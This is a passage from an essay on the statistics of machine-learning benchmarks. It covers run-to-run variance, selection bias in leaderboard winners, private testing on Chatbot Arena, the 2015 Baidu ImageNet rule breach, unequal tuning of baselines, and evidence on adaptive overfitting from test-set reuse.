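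Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. If a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of questions, temperature 0 turns a 60% chance into certain success and a 40% chance into certain failure. This removes the randomness within each question but triples the variance between questions, and repeating the questions cannot reduce it. The model may also get worse. In the data from Bjarnason and colleagues, one model solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at 0.

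These agents solve many tasks on some attempts and fail them on others. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once and only 15.5% every time. In a starker case from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, a model scored 0.80 in its first run of an expense-claim task and 0.10 in its third.

Averaging over hundreds of tasks smooths out much of this variation, but a company that uses an agent for one job doesn't get that benefit. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times on the task of improving a program that predicts flight delays. Two runs of the same pairing typically differed more than the averages of different pairings did. When they compared two agents on the same model by averaging three runs of each, the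 weaker agent came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimated that telling the agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

The same experiment could detect the larger effect of switching to a bigger model from the same family, which improved the average result by seven standard errors. Even so, the smaller model would have had the better result in 28% of comparisons that ran each model once.

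Chance is unlikely to reverse a large gap between models. *SpaceAct* (2026), a test of reasoning about space and time, ran three current models with three seeds on four families of puzzles. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 98.4, GPT-6 Astra 83.8 and Gemini 4 Argon 48.9, with standard errors below 2 points, and the order never changed. The comparison leaves out two families of puzzles on which some of Claude's runs did not finish. Few adjacent models on a crowded leaderboard are 15 points apart, however.

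Repeating a test does not reduce the variation that comes from its choice of questions. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that on the 30-question AIME 2024 contest, the standard error of a score fell from 1.8 points with 16 answers per question to 0.7 with 64. The score with 64 answers is a precise estimate of how the model does on those 30 questions, but another 30 of the same kind could still give a quite different score. Scores on Terminal-Bench's leaderboard are also generally averages over several repetitions, according to Epoch AI, but they still depend on which 66 tasks the benchmark includes.

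### What repetition costs

The usual objection to repeated runs is the expense. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs of each agent, and a 1-point improvement about 36. Their 120 runs used 25.58 billion tokens, so 36 runs of one agent would use nearly 8 billion. They acknowledge that this is a real problem for university groups like their own, but argue that decisions based on noise cost more in the end. Reinforcement learning can be even more expensive, since five runs of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days of computing on one graphics chip.

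Detecting a small improvement can take more runs than a team can afford, but a 10-point gap on SWE-bench Verified usually needs only one or two. Comparing two models task by task requires no extra runs if their answers were saved, and neither does calculating the standard error of a single run. A small budget is a good reason to run few repetitions, but not to omit the uncertainty from a published score.

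Some ways of repeating an experiment take less computing time. Bouthillier and colleagues found that 100 repetitions took 1,070 hours with a new search for settings each time, but 21 hours when they searched once and randomised everything else. This was the best of the less time-consuming methods. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that groups with three to ten runs combine the results from all the games and report an interval. They also replace the median with the average of the middle half of the scores, which is much steadier. Their intervals are somewhat too narrow with only three runs.

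For a finished language model, new questions are a better buy than repeated ones. Suppose a budget covers *N* answers, with *K* answers to each question. Let *V* be the variance between questions in how likely the model is to get them right, and *E* the average variance of its answers to a single question. From Miller's formulas, the variance of the score is

$$\frac{K V + E}{N}$$

For a fixed total number of answers, the variance is smallest when *K* is 1. In Miller's example, where *V* is 1/12 and *E* is 1/6, answering half as many questions twice raises the variance by a third. Repeating questions makes sense once every question has been used, which happens almost immediately on a test with 66 tasks.

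### A precise score on a bad test

Error bars measure how much a score would change with another sample from the same source, but that source may differ from the data a program will be used on. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka scored each program on a million flights from 2006, which made the error from the choice of flights about 20 times smaller than the differences between runs. On a million flights from 2007, the same programs kept only a third of their improvement over the starting code. The error bars were correct for 2006, but a user would want to know how well the programs work on the next year's flights.

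Faulty questions cause the same trouble. The two equally good coding models in the earlier example scored about 56% and 62% because one remembered more of the expected names. On SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks, that gap is more than twice its unpaired standard error of 2.6 points, so it passes the usual significance test. Adding thousands of tasks with the same faults would narrow the interval and make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

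## Reporting the best of many attempts

The error bars calculated so far apply to a model chosen before anyone saw any scores. A leaderboard's top model is chosen afterwards because it has the highest score, so its score is also subject to the selection effect.

Take ten equally good models, each with an 80% chance of answering any question correctly, and give them all a test of 500 questions. Each score has a standard error of 1.8 points, so the ten scores scatter around 80% and one of them comes first. Write Φ(*x*) for the probability that a single score lands no more than *x* standard errors above its true value. If the models' errors are independent, all ten stay below that mark with probability Φ(*x*)¹⁰, and the highest of them lands on average at

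$$e_{10} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, d\left[\Phi(x)^{10}\right] \approx 1.54$$

standard errors above the true value. The expected top score is therefore 80 + 1.54 × 1.79, or about 82.8%. The same luck works in reverse at the bottom, where the expected score is 77.2%. A reader would see a gap of more than five points between first and last place, with no difference in ability behind it.

Independent errors are the extreme case. All ten models answer the same questions, so an unusually hard test lowers every score, and only the luck that a model doesn't share with the others can put it first. If the answers of any two models have correlation ρ, the lift shrinks to

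$$\text{lift} = e_n \times SE \times \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

The paired-gap finding in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* implies that ρ is about one half on many tests. At that value, the expected top score is 81.9%.

| Equally good models | Lift with independent errors (points) | Lift with ρ = 0.5 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 3.2 |

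Testing the winner on 500 new questions from the same source removes the lift. Its expected score is then 80%, because luck on the old questions doesn't carry over. The organiser has to name the winner before the new test, though. If all ten models answer the new questions and the organiser again reports the best score, it will again be about 82.8%. Averaging the winner's old and new scores removes only half of the lift.

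Xu and colleagues got their estimate of 0.9 points for SWE-bench Verified by resampling its tasks. They drew 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and ranked all 173 models again on that draw. They then measured how far the new winner's score on the draw exceeded its score on the full test, averaged this excess over 5,000 draws, and scaled it down to match the lower noise of a 500-task test. This method doesn't assume that the models are equal or require knowing how their errors are correlated. The estimate is small partly because the leading agents solve and fail largely the same tasks.

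They also tried the fresh-test idea directly, on 14 benchmarks. One random half of the tasks picked the ranking and the other half rescored the models. The first-place score was off by 2.38 points on average, and their correction reduced this to 0.73. (Half a test is noisier than a whole one, so 2.38 is more than the error on the full benchmarks.)

During 2025 the record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, and seven of the rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Beating the record by half a point is very weak evidence of a better model. The seven small rises may still reflect real improvement, because the record each one replaced was probably inflated too.

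### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

All of this concerns models that appear on the leaderboard. A company can also make many attempts and show only one, in which case nobody outside the company can correct for the number of attempts.

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical model called Bradley–Terry turns the votes into ratings *r*, such that model *i* beats model *j* with probability

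$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of votes, and a lead of 10 points means winning about 51%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues reported that a few companies had tested many unreleased versions of their models on the site at once, under anonymous labels, and published only the score they preferred. The researchers collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They attributed 27 of these models to Meta, in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Another 16 Meta versions on the site's image-understanding leaderboard brought its total to 43. They found no unnamed models from academic laboratories. These counts are approximate because models are sometimes wrong about who made them. Several of the researchers disclosed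 that they worked for Cohere, which also competes on the site.

The paper estimates the benefit in two ways. The first is a simulation in which a company tests several versions with an average rating of 1200 and keeps the best. The paper reports a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions in one place and about 100 points from 10 versions in another, which can't both describe the same simulation.

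The second was an experiment on the live site, in which the researchers submitted the same small Cohere model twice without telling the organisers. One copy got a rating of 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, which got 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

The organisers of the site, then called LMArena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They objected that the simulation drew numbers from a bell curve whose width the researchers had picked, so the width determined the answer. In their own simulation, based on real votes, testing 50 private versions with 3,000 votes each gave an advantage of about 11 points, which vanished as new votes came in. They noted that the confidence intervals for the ratings of the two identical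 copies overlapped. They also said that private testing was open to every company under a policy published in March 2024, and that they had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

The organisers' figure of 11 points is about right for what it measures. Between evenly matched models, a win rate based on *n* votes has a standard error of 50/√*n* percentage points, and each percentage point is worth about 7 rating points. With 3,000 votes, the standard error is about 6 rating points, and the best of 50 identical versions would be rated about 14 points too high. But the site required only 1,000 votes, which gives a standard error of 11 points, so the best of 27 identical versions would be rated about 22 points too high.

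The overlapping intervals don't help the organisers' case much. They show that chance alone could explain the difference between the two copies' ratings, and a company that publishes the higher of two such ratings benefits from chance. But two copies are too few to show how large that benefit usually is.

### When picking the best version is progress

The organisers make their better argument in *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation. A company's versions usually differ in quality, and a benchmark is for picking the one that people prefer, so only the part of the gain that comes from noisy ratings is a distortion.

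The two parts can be separated with a little algebra. Suppose the versions' true ratings have a standard deviation of τ and the voting noise has a standard deviation of σ, both roughly bell-shaped. The best of *n* versions then gets a published rating that is higher than the average version's by *eₙ*√(τ² + σ²), and the share of this that is real is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

If the 27 versions truly differ by about 10 points and each has 1,000 votes, the winner's rating is about 30 points above the average version's. About 13 points of that lead are real improvement and 16 are luck. With 3,000 votes each, the lead is smaller, with about 17 points real and 7 luck. If the versions are copies of one another, the whole lead is luck. Nobody outside the companies knows how much their versions differ, so neither side can settle the size of the distortion, but more votes reduce it in every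 case.

The real part of the gain counts as progress for users only if the company releases the version that won. According to the abstract of the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the company with 27 private versions then listed one model publicly on the leaderboard, where it took second place. The company, Meta, released a different model to users. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), the organisers described the leaderboard entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. They added the released version to the leaderboard separately.

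Testing more versions also gives a company more data, because the site shares users' prompts with the companies whose models answer them. Singh and colleagues received 5.9% of the prompts with one version running and 19.4% with three. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word the following month, so training on one month's prompts can help a model with the next month's. The researchers trained a small model on three mixtures of data. As the share of Arena data rose from none to 70%, the model's win rate against a Llama model rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on 500 difficult Arena prompts, but its MMLU score did not improve. LMArena pointed out that a language model judged the answers to this fixed set of prompts, so the result may not carry over to human votes on the live site.

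### What Arena changed

Since September 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site has labelled a model's score "preliminary" if the votes came from anonymous testing. The label stays until the model has collected enough new votes after its release. This is another form of the fresh test, and it is a good remedy as long as the old votes are dropped from the score. If they are kept, a model that gained 16 points by luck from 1,000 old votes would still have about 5 of those points after 2,000 new votes. The current policy, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, doesn't specify what happens to the old votes. Arena is able to exclude them, since in July 2026 it recalculated the scores of Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

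The policy also requires a company that gets an early leaderboard score to confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Arena now keeps a public list of the models it has retired. Singh and colleagues had complained that the site had quietly stopped showing 205 of 243 public models.

Arena has not adopted their two main proposals, to publish every version's score and to limit each company to about three versions at a time. Companies may still test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw a version before the test ends. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reported more than 300 such tests alongside 400 public models. Arena also has more revenue at stake than it did as an academic project. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that Arena's paid evaluation service reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. If its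 customers include the companies it ranks, as seems likely, strict limits on private testing would be awkward to impose.

### Two hundred submissions to ImageNet

Meta's private tests followed the site's rules, but ten years earlier a team at the Chinese company Baidu broke the rules of the ImageNet challenge to get the same kind of advantage.

The organisers of the ImageNet challenge kept the test labels on a server and allowed each team two submissions a week. ImageNet (2015) announced that the Baidu team used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between November 2014 and May 2015, about four times the limit. More than 40 of the submissions came within five days in March. The organisers said the extra submissions let the team pick the best of many very similar solutions and use the test results to decide what to work on next.

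The Register (2015) reported that Baidu had claimed a record error rate of 4.58%, compared with 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft. Picking the best submission probably explains only part of that lead. The test had 100,000 images, so a score near 4.6% has a standard error of about 0.07 percentage points. By chance, the best of 200 independent and equally good attempts would beat their average by only about 0.18 points, and by less if the attempts were similar. The second advantage is harder to quantify.

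The organisers said the results could not be compared with other teams' and asked Baidu to stay out for 12 months. The team apologised. Baidu's inquiry found that a team leader had told junior engineers to exceed the limit, and the company dismissed a senior scientist, according to AIwire (2015).

### Unequal tuning

One side can get more attempts even when no company tests in secret. Researchers choose the settings of nearly every method by trial and error, and they naturally spend more time tuning a new method of their own than the *baseline*, the older method they compare it with.

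Suppose a new method and an old one are equally good, in that a randomly chosen setting of either scores 80% on average with a standard deviation of 2 points. If researchers try 50 settings of the new method and two of the old one, the best of the 50 will score about 84.5% and the best of the two about 81.1%, so the new method will win by more than three points. The calculation is the same as for the ten equal models.

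A fresh test doesn't necessarily help here. If the settings differ in quality, the new method's best setting will keep much of its lead on new questions because it is a better setting. The comparison is misleading only when read as a claim about the two methods, since the old one might have done just as well with 48 more tries.

Several fields have found apparent progress of this sort in their past work. *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) reviewed a decade of papers on text search. Dozens of experiments reported improvements, many statistically significant, but there was little sign that search had improved overall. The baselines were often worse than the median system from the original TREC contests, and only a handful of experiments beat the best TREC system. Each paper could truthfully report a gain without the field advancing, because the next paper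 started again from a weak baseline.

*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) used the same kind of large automatic search to choose settings for each of several neural networks that predict the next word. The well-tuned LSTM, a recurrent network design from 1997, beat newer designs whose published results had been better, including one designed by a computer program. It also set new records on two standard collections of text.

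Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, compared versions of the generative adversarial network, which learns to produce realistic images by training one network to fool another. Most versions reached similar scores with enough tuning and restarts from new random numbers, and none consistently beat the original.

In *metric learning*, a network learns to place similar items, such as two photographs of the same kind of bird, close together. Papers had claimed to more than double the accuracy of methods a decade old. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, in *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), found that many of them compared methods that used different networks, or checked the test score during training and reported the highest. When the methods used the same network and the same search for settings, the improvements over the years were marginal at best.

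These findings show that a series of published records can rise for years while the best available method barely improves. They come from particular fields at particular times, and they don't show that new designs never help. Transformers later replaced LSTMs in language modelling, and nobody explains that by tuning alone.

The objection from *Feedback on Figure 7* applies here too, since finding good settings is useful work, as Dehghani and colleagues accept. An engineer who wants a program to use today should take the best tuned one. But someone deciding which method to develop further needs to know what each can do with equal effort, so for them, extra attempts with one method spoil the comparison. Many papers show which tuned program performs best but draw conclusions about which method is better.

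### What can be done about it

Limiting submissions is the oldest remedy, but it does less against lucky scores than one might expect. In the 500-question example, with independent errors, cutting the number of equally good attempts from 100 to 10 reduces the lift from 4.5 to 2.8 points. Making the test four times as long halves the lift whatever the number of attempts. Limits are more useful against teams that learn from their scores. They need enforcement, as the case of the 30 accounts shows, and they can't work when the test questions and answers are public, because anyone can then run the test privately.

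Under Xu and colleagues' sizing rule, reducing the 0.9 points on SWE-bench Verified to 0.1 would take a test of about 40,000 tasks. That is far more than anyone could check by hand, so correcting the published score is more practical.

The correction uses only the models on the leaderboard, so it can't allow for 26 versions that never appeared there. Readers can account for those only if the company discloses them. If a company stated how many versions it had tested, readers could roughly estimate the lift from a table like the one above. The count would still be vague, because it isn't clear whether two checkpoints from one training run are one attempt or two. Publishing all the scores would be more informative, since their spread would also give an idea of how much the versions truly differ.

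Equal tuning budgets, which usually give each method the same number of trials, make comparisons between methods fairer, but only roughly fair. A method with ten settings to adjust needs more trials than one with two, and whoever chooses the range of values to search can unintentionally favour one method. An old method may also start with good default settings that other people found through tuning years ago.

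Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, in *Show Your Work* (2019), proposed publishing the whole relation between effort and result. Researchers record the score of every trial on *validation data*, examples they set aside for choosing settings. From these they calculate the expected best score after *n* trials:

$$E[\text{best of } n] = \sum_{v} v \left[\hat{P}(V \le v)^n - \hat{P}(V < v)^n\right]$$

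Here *v* runs over the distinct scores in the trials, and the two probabilities are the shares of trials that scored at most *v* and less than *v*.

Suppose five trials of method A score 80, 80, 81, 81 and 82, and five trials of method B score 70, 74, 78, 82 and 86. If we draw one trial of each at random, A scores higher on average, at 80.8 to 78.0. If we draw two with replacement and keep the better score, the averages tie at 81.2. With the best of three, B leads by 82.8 to 81.4. A paper that reported only the best of all five trials would rank B first, but a reader who could train only once would do better on average with A.

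Dodge and colleagues found several published comparisons whose conclusions would have changed with more or less computing. Reproducing published results required from hours to weeks of computing. Drawing the curve takes almost no extra computing, because the researchers have already run the trials.

The highest validation scores are partly due to luck, so the final comparison still needs test data that wasn't used to make the choice. The method also needs enough trials to estimate the probabilities. Developers of the largest language models can do very few full training runs. They do most of their tuning on smaller models or in the later stages of training, and usually only they know how many attempts they made there.

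## Reusing one test set for years

A lucky score can also influence later models. Suppose a published change to a network raises its ImageNet score by half a point, partly through luck with those particular test images. Other groups copy the change, try their own and keep whatever raises the score again. In this process, called *adaptive overfitting*, nobody trains on the test images, but each generation of models carries a little more information about them, and the score slowly stops measuring performance on unseen data.

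In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt recalls that statisticians wanted test sets locked away, but machine-learning researchers put them on the internet. More than 15,000 papers have reported results on CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 test images.

In *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, Arora and Zhang (2021) describe how much reusing a test set can distort scores in theory. If researchers design *t* models without looking at the test set and then score them all at once on *N* questions, the largest error among the scores is of order √(log *t*/*N*). If each design can depend on earlier scores, the error can be of order √(*t*/*N*). For 15,000 models and 10,000 images, ignoring constants, the first error is about 3 percentage points and the second is more than 100, so in the worst case the scores could be worthless.

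### Climbing a leaderboard by guessing

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that produces an error of this second kind without any machine learning. In a competition with *N* yes-or-no questions and hidden answers, an entrant submits a list of answers and gets back a score.

1. Submit *i* lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that scored 50% or more, and discard the rest.
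3. For each question, take the answer that most of the kept lists give, and submit the result.

With 4,000 questions, a random list typically lands about 0.8 points above or below 50%, and the kept lists average 50.6%. So on any one question, a kept list is very slightly more likely to be right than wrong. A majority vote adds up these slight advantages. Using a bell-curve approximation, the expected score of the vote is

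$$\Phi\left(0.56\sqrt{i/N}\right) \approx \frac{1}{2} + 0.22\sqrt{i/N}$$

where Φ is again the bell-curve probability, and the simpler form holds while *i* is much smaller than *N*. The false gain grows with the square root of the number of submissions, much faster than the gain from reporting the best single list:

| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote of the kept lists |
|---|---|---|
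| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% |
| 400 | 52.3% | 57.1% |
| 4,000 | 52.9% | 71.4% |

On any other questions, the vote is right half the time. Blum and Hardt ran the attack on a simulated competition with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The final submission did well on those 4,000 but no better than chance on the other 8,000. Rounding the published scores helps only if it is very coarse. For a test of this size, the organiser would have to round to steps of more than about 1.6 percentage points. Kaggle, a website that hosts such competitions, rounded to five decimal places.

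Honest researchers don't submit random answers, but they do try many changes, keep the ones that scored well and combine them.

### How the Ladder limits the damage

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, releases a submission's score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by more than a set margin. Otherwise the entrant sees the old best score again, so they can't tell which failed submissions were slightly better than chance.

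In the version for practical use, the margin is one standard error of the paired difference between the two submissions. Two random lists disagree on about half the questions, so the margin is about 1.1 points on a test of 4,000. Once the record is 52%, a random list has to reach about 53.1% to get a new score released, which happens about once in 20,000 tries. The number of released scores then grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, and the false gain is at most of order √(log *i*/*N*).

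For a fixed margin, Blum and Hardt proved that the best released score stays close to the truth (within order (log(*iN*)/*N*)^(1/3)) whatever strategy the entrant uses. With a margin of one point, the record can improve at most about 100 times. The entrant learns only when those improvements came and how large they were, so there are few enough possible histories to bound the error in all of them at once.

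The guarantee covers only the best score so far. This restriction makes the guarantee possible, because under standard assumptions no efficient method can give accurate scores for many more than *N*² models that an entrant chooses adaptively. The Ladder also hides small but real improvements. Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle photo-rating contest with the Ladder and got almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own system. This is good evidence that the rule does little harm, but the replay couldn't show much benefit because the contest had little overfitting to prevent.

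### Scores fell on new data

To find out whether real benchmarks had worn out in this way, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, scored old models on new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They built these sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. They took images from the same sources, and for ImageNet from a similar period, and gave the people checking the labels the original instructions.

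Every model's accuracy fell, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the loss equaled about five years of progress. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%.

Write *L* for a model's error rate, *S* and *S′* for the old and new test sets, and *D* and *D′* for the sources they came from. The change in error has three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

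The first bracket is adaptive overfitting, the second is the difference between the two sources, and the third is chance, which accounts for at most about one percentage point on 10,000 images. The newest models lost the least accuracy. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a method from before modern neural networks fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. If overfitting were the main cause, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most tuning on the old test set.

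Recht and colleagues therefore blame the second bracket, and have direct evidence that it can be large. They paid workers to pick out the candidate images that showed a given class, such as a breed of dog. When the researchers chose images that workers had picked about as often as the original ones, average accuracy fell by 11.8 points. When they chose the images that workers picked most often, it rose by 2.1 points, although the labels were correct in both sets.

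*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) used Kaggle competitions to study test-set reuse without the differences that arise when two test sets are collected separately. Kaggle usually divides each competition's test questions at random into a public part, which determines the running leaderboard, and a private part, which determines the winner and gives entrants no feedback until the end. Across 120 competitions, one with more than 35,000 submissions, public and private scores mostly agreed. Among the top tenth of submissions in the most popular competitions, the gap was about a point at most. The few competitions with large gaps had tiny test sets (in one case, 90 public questions) or a split that wasn't random.

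MNIST provides a similar check over a much longer period. Its creators made 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000, and the rest were lost. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reconstructed the missing 50,000 from the original government collection. After 25 years of public use, the official digits were slightly easier than the lost ones. A version of the LeNet-5 network misclassified 0.82% of the official digits and 1.08% of the lost ones. Overfitting may not explain the whole gap, because nearly half of the official test digits come from 48 Census Bureau employees with very clean handwriting.

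Reusing a test set therefore seems to have inflated scores by a point or less on Kaggle and MNIST. Models scored 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, probably mostly because those images were slightly harder. For *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2023) rebuilt ImageNet by searching the captions of a huge web collection. Models trained on ImageNet also did much worse on the rebuilt version, whose images within each class were far more varied.

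### Rankings largely held

The models in the study by Recht and colleagues kept nearly the same order on the new images. AlexNet, the network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, ranked 64th on both versions of ImageNet. The top model fell to third and the fourth-ranked model rose to first, but both scored 72.2% on the new images. Each extra percentage point of accuracy on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test.

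Recht and colleagues suggest a simple model of how scores can fall while the order survives. Give each classifier a skill *s*, and let the difficulty of the images follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The classifier's accuracy is then

$$\Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

A harder test has a higher μ, which lowers every model's accuracy but can't change their ranking. Two models that score 90% and 80% might drop to 81% and 67%, with the stronger one losing less, as in the real data. The researchers offer this only as an illustration. It assumes that models differ in a single skill, so it would fail if some were good at something that only the old test rewarded.

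On the lost MNIST digits, the order of the classifiers was also nearly perfect, and the best one on the official test was still the best. Yadav and Bottou credit the precision of paired comparisons for this. In their example, one classifier makes 200 mistakes on 10,000 digits and another makes 170, with 40 digits that only the first gets wrong and 10 that only the second does. After correcting for 50 experiments on the same test, the first classifier's error rate could be anywhere from 1.5% to 2.5%, a range that includes the second's 1.7%. But the conclusion that the second is better would survive a correction for 4,545 comparisons. (The correction assumes that researchers plan the comparisons in advance, so it covers heavy use better than it covers adaptive use.)

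ImageNot replaces ImageNet's training data and classes as well as its test set, and the main network designs still kept their ImageNet order. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) chose 1,000 nouns that aren't in ImageNet and found 1,000 web images for each by matching captions, without anyone checking the labels. They gave six designs, from AlexNet to ConvNeXt (2022), the same amount of tuning. The best reached about 50% accuracy, compared with about 85% on ImageNet, but each design's improvement over AlexNet was similar on both datasets.

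This is strong evidence that a decade of designs had not merely adapted to ImageNet's peculiarities. However, the six designs are milestones that differ widely in quality, so the result can't show whether models from two papers published in the same month would keep their order. Roelofs and colleagues decided not to study rankings on Kaggle because chance alone can reshuffle them when many entries have almost equal scores.

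### Hardt's argument

Hardt argues that the main lesson of the ImageNet era is that model rankings often carry over from one dataset to another, while accuracy scores rarely do. Hardt calls rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks. A field can therefore use a shared test for years to decide which designs to build on, even if the accuracy figures themselves shouldn't be trusted. Hardt also calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because researchers broke the rules that were supposed to keep test sets valid and still made progress.

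Hardt helped write the Ladder paper, the Kaggle study, ImageNot and much of the theory about why reuse does so little harm. Other researchers wrote the MNIST study, which reaches the same conclusion.

There are several explanations for why the worst case didn't happen, and they could all be partly right.

One explanation for why reusing a test set causes less overfitting than expected is that models make similar predictions. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) is the best-known statement of this view. If two networks get nearly the same images right, chance can do little to separate their scores, and a thousand such networks overfit like a much smaller number of independent ones. Recht and colleagues found that the networks they tested on CIFAR-10 shared many errors. Arora and Zhang object that the calculation in the 2019 paper needs an assumption about mistakes on hard examples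 that is difficult to check.

Another possible reason reused test sets have held up is that many benchmarks have many classes. A random guess among 1,000 labels is almost always wrong, so its score reveals little about the answers. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that with *m* classes the largest possible false gain from *k* submissions on *n* questions falls from order √(*k*/*n*) to roughly the larger of √(*k* log *n*/(*mn*)) and *k*/*n*. For 1,000 submissions on 50,000 ImageNet images, ignoring constants, it falls from 14 percentage points to 2. This can't be the whole explanation, since CIFAR-10 and MNIST have only ten classes each and also held up well.

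The third concerns the habits of researchers. Blum and Hardt point out that anyone who uses the test set only to check whether a new model is well above the previous best is in effect following the Ladder. A field that ignores everything except clear new records might do this unintentionally. I find this the least convincing of the three, because researchers usually see the exact score of every attempt, including the failures, and do celebrate tiny gains in their papers. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes tuning on the test set as common practice and says that no earlier study had isolated what happens to a ranking when every model in it is tuned that way.

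### Why language models are harder

Hardt does not expect this record to continue automatically. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports his view that AI benchmarks are now fundamentally broken but fixable.

The main reason Hardt gives in his essay is that nobody outside the developer knows what a large language model was trained on. ImageNet models all learned from the same 1.2 million images, so a better score meant a better method. A weaker language model can beat a stronger one if its training data prepared it better for the test. Hardt proposes training every model a little further on the same task-specific data before testing it. This would even out their preparation, but outsiders can do it only if the developer allows further training.

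Rankings that combine many tasks are also less stable, and voting theory helps explain why. No way of combining tasks is perfect, and the more varied the tasks are, the more the order of the leaders can depend on irrelevant changes. People also find it increasingly hard to grade the best models' answers. Models can grade each other, but they tend to favour their own answers. When the model being tested is at least as good as the judge, even the best statistical correction for this bias helps no more than doubling the number of human-graded answers would.

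*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) finds that comparisons of leading models have largely moved from peer-reviewed papers to press releases and company blog posts, which highlight selected benchmarks. If researchers' shared habit of paying attention only to clear records on one common test did protect ImageNet, it offers less protection when each company chooses its own tests.

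Another difference, which Hardt's essay doesn't mention, is test size. CIFAR-10 and MNIST have 10,000 test images each, which Roelofs and colleagues suggest as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive overfitting. SWE-bench Verified, with 500 tasks, and GPQA Diamond are far smaller. On 500 yes-or-no questions, the random-guess attack reaches about 60% after 100 submissions. But popular language-model tests are now often replaced after a year or two, which leaves less time for adaptive overfitting.

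*Dynamic benchmarks* are an alternative to a fixed test. People collect new examples that fool the current models, developers train on those examples, and the cycle repeats. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt's group proved that progress can stall after a few rounds.

### What would count against the reassuring view

The clearest evidence that reusing a test set causes overfitting would be a fresh test from the same source on which scores fell more for the newest models than for older ones, or on which the leaders changed places more than chance can explain. There are already some mild signs of this. In many of the Kaggle competitions, the gaps between public and private scores were larger than chance predicts, and they were most unusual among the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting should be strongest. These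 gaps were small, but the differences between leaders' scores are usually small too.

There is similar evidence from ImageNet. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) relabelled the old test images more carefully. Accuracy on the old labels predicted accuracy on the new ones well for the weaker half of the models, but less well for the stronger ones. This suggests that some of the later progress came from learning the original labellers' habits. Northcutt and colleagues found a more extreme form of this on the mislabelled images.

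*Overtuning* happens when further tuning picks a setting that looks better on the data used to choose it but does worse on new data. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found it in about 40% of tuning runs and none in the rest.

As Recht and colleagues acknowledge, the replications of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet also could not detect whether reuse had inflated every model's score by the same amount. Such inflation would leave the rankings unchanged, and the resulting drop in scores on the new test sets would be impossible to separate from the effect of harder images. Detecting it would take a new test set drawn from exactly the same source. MNIST and Kaggle had one because somebody had set test data aside at the start.

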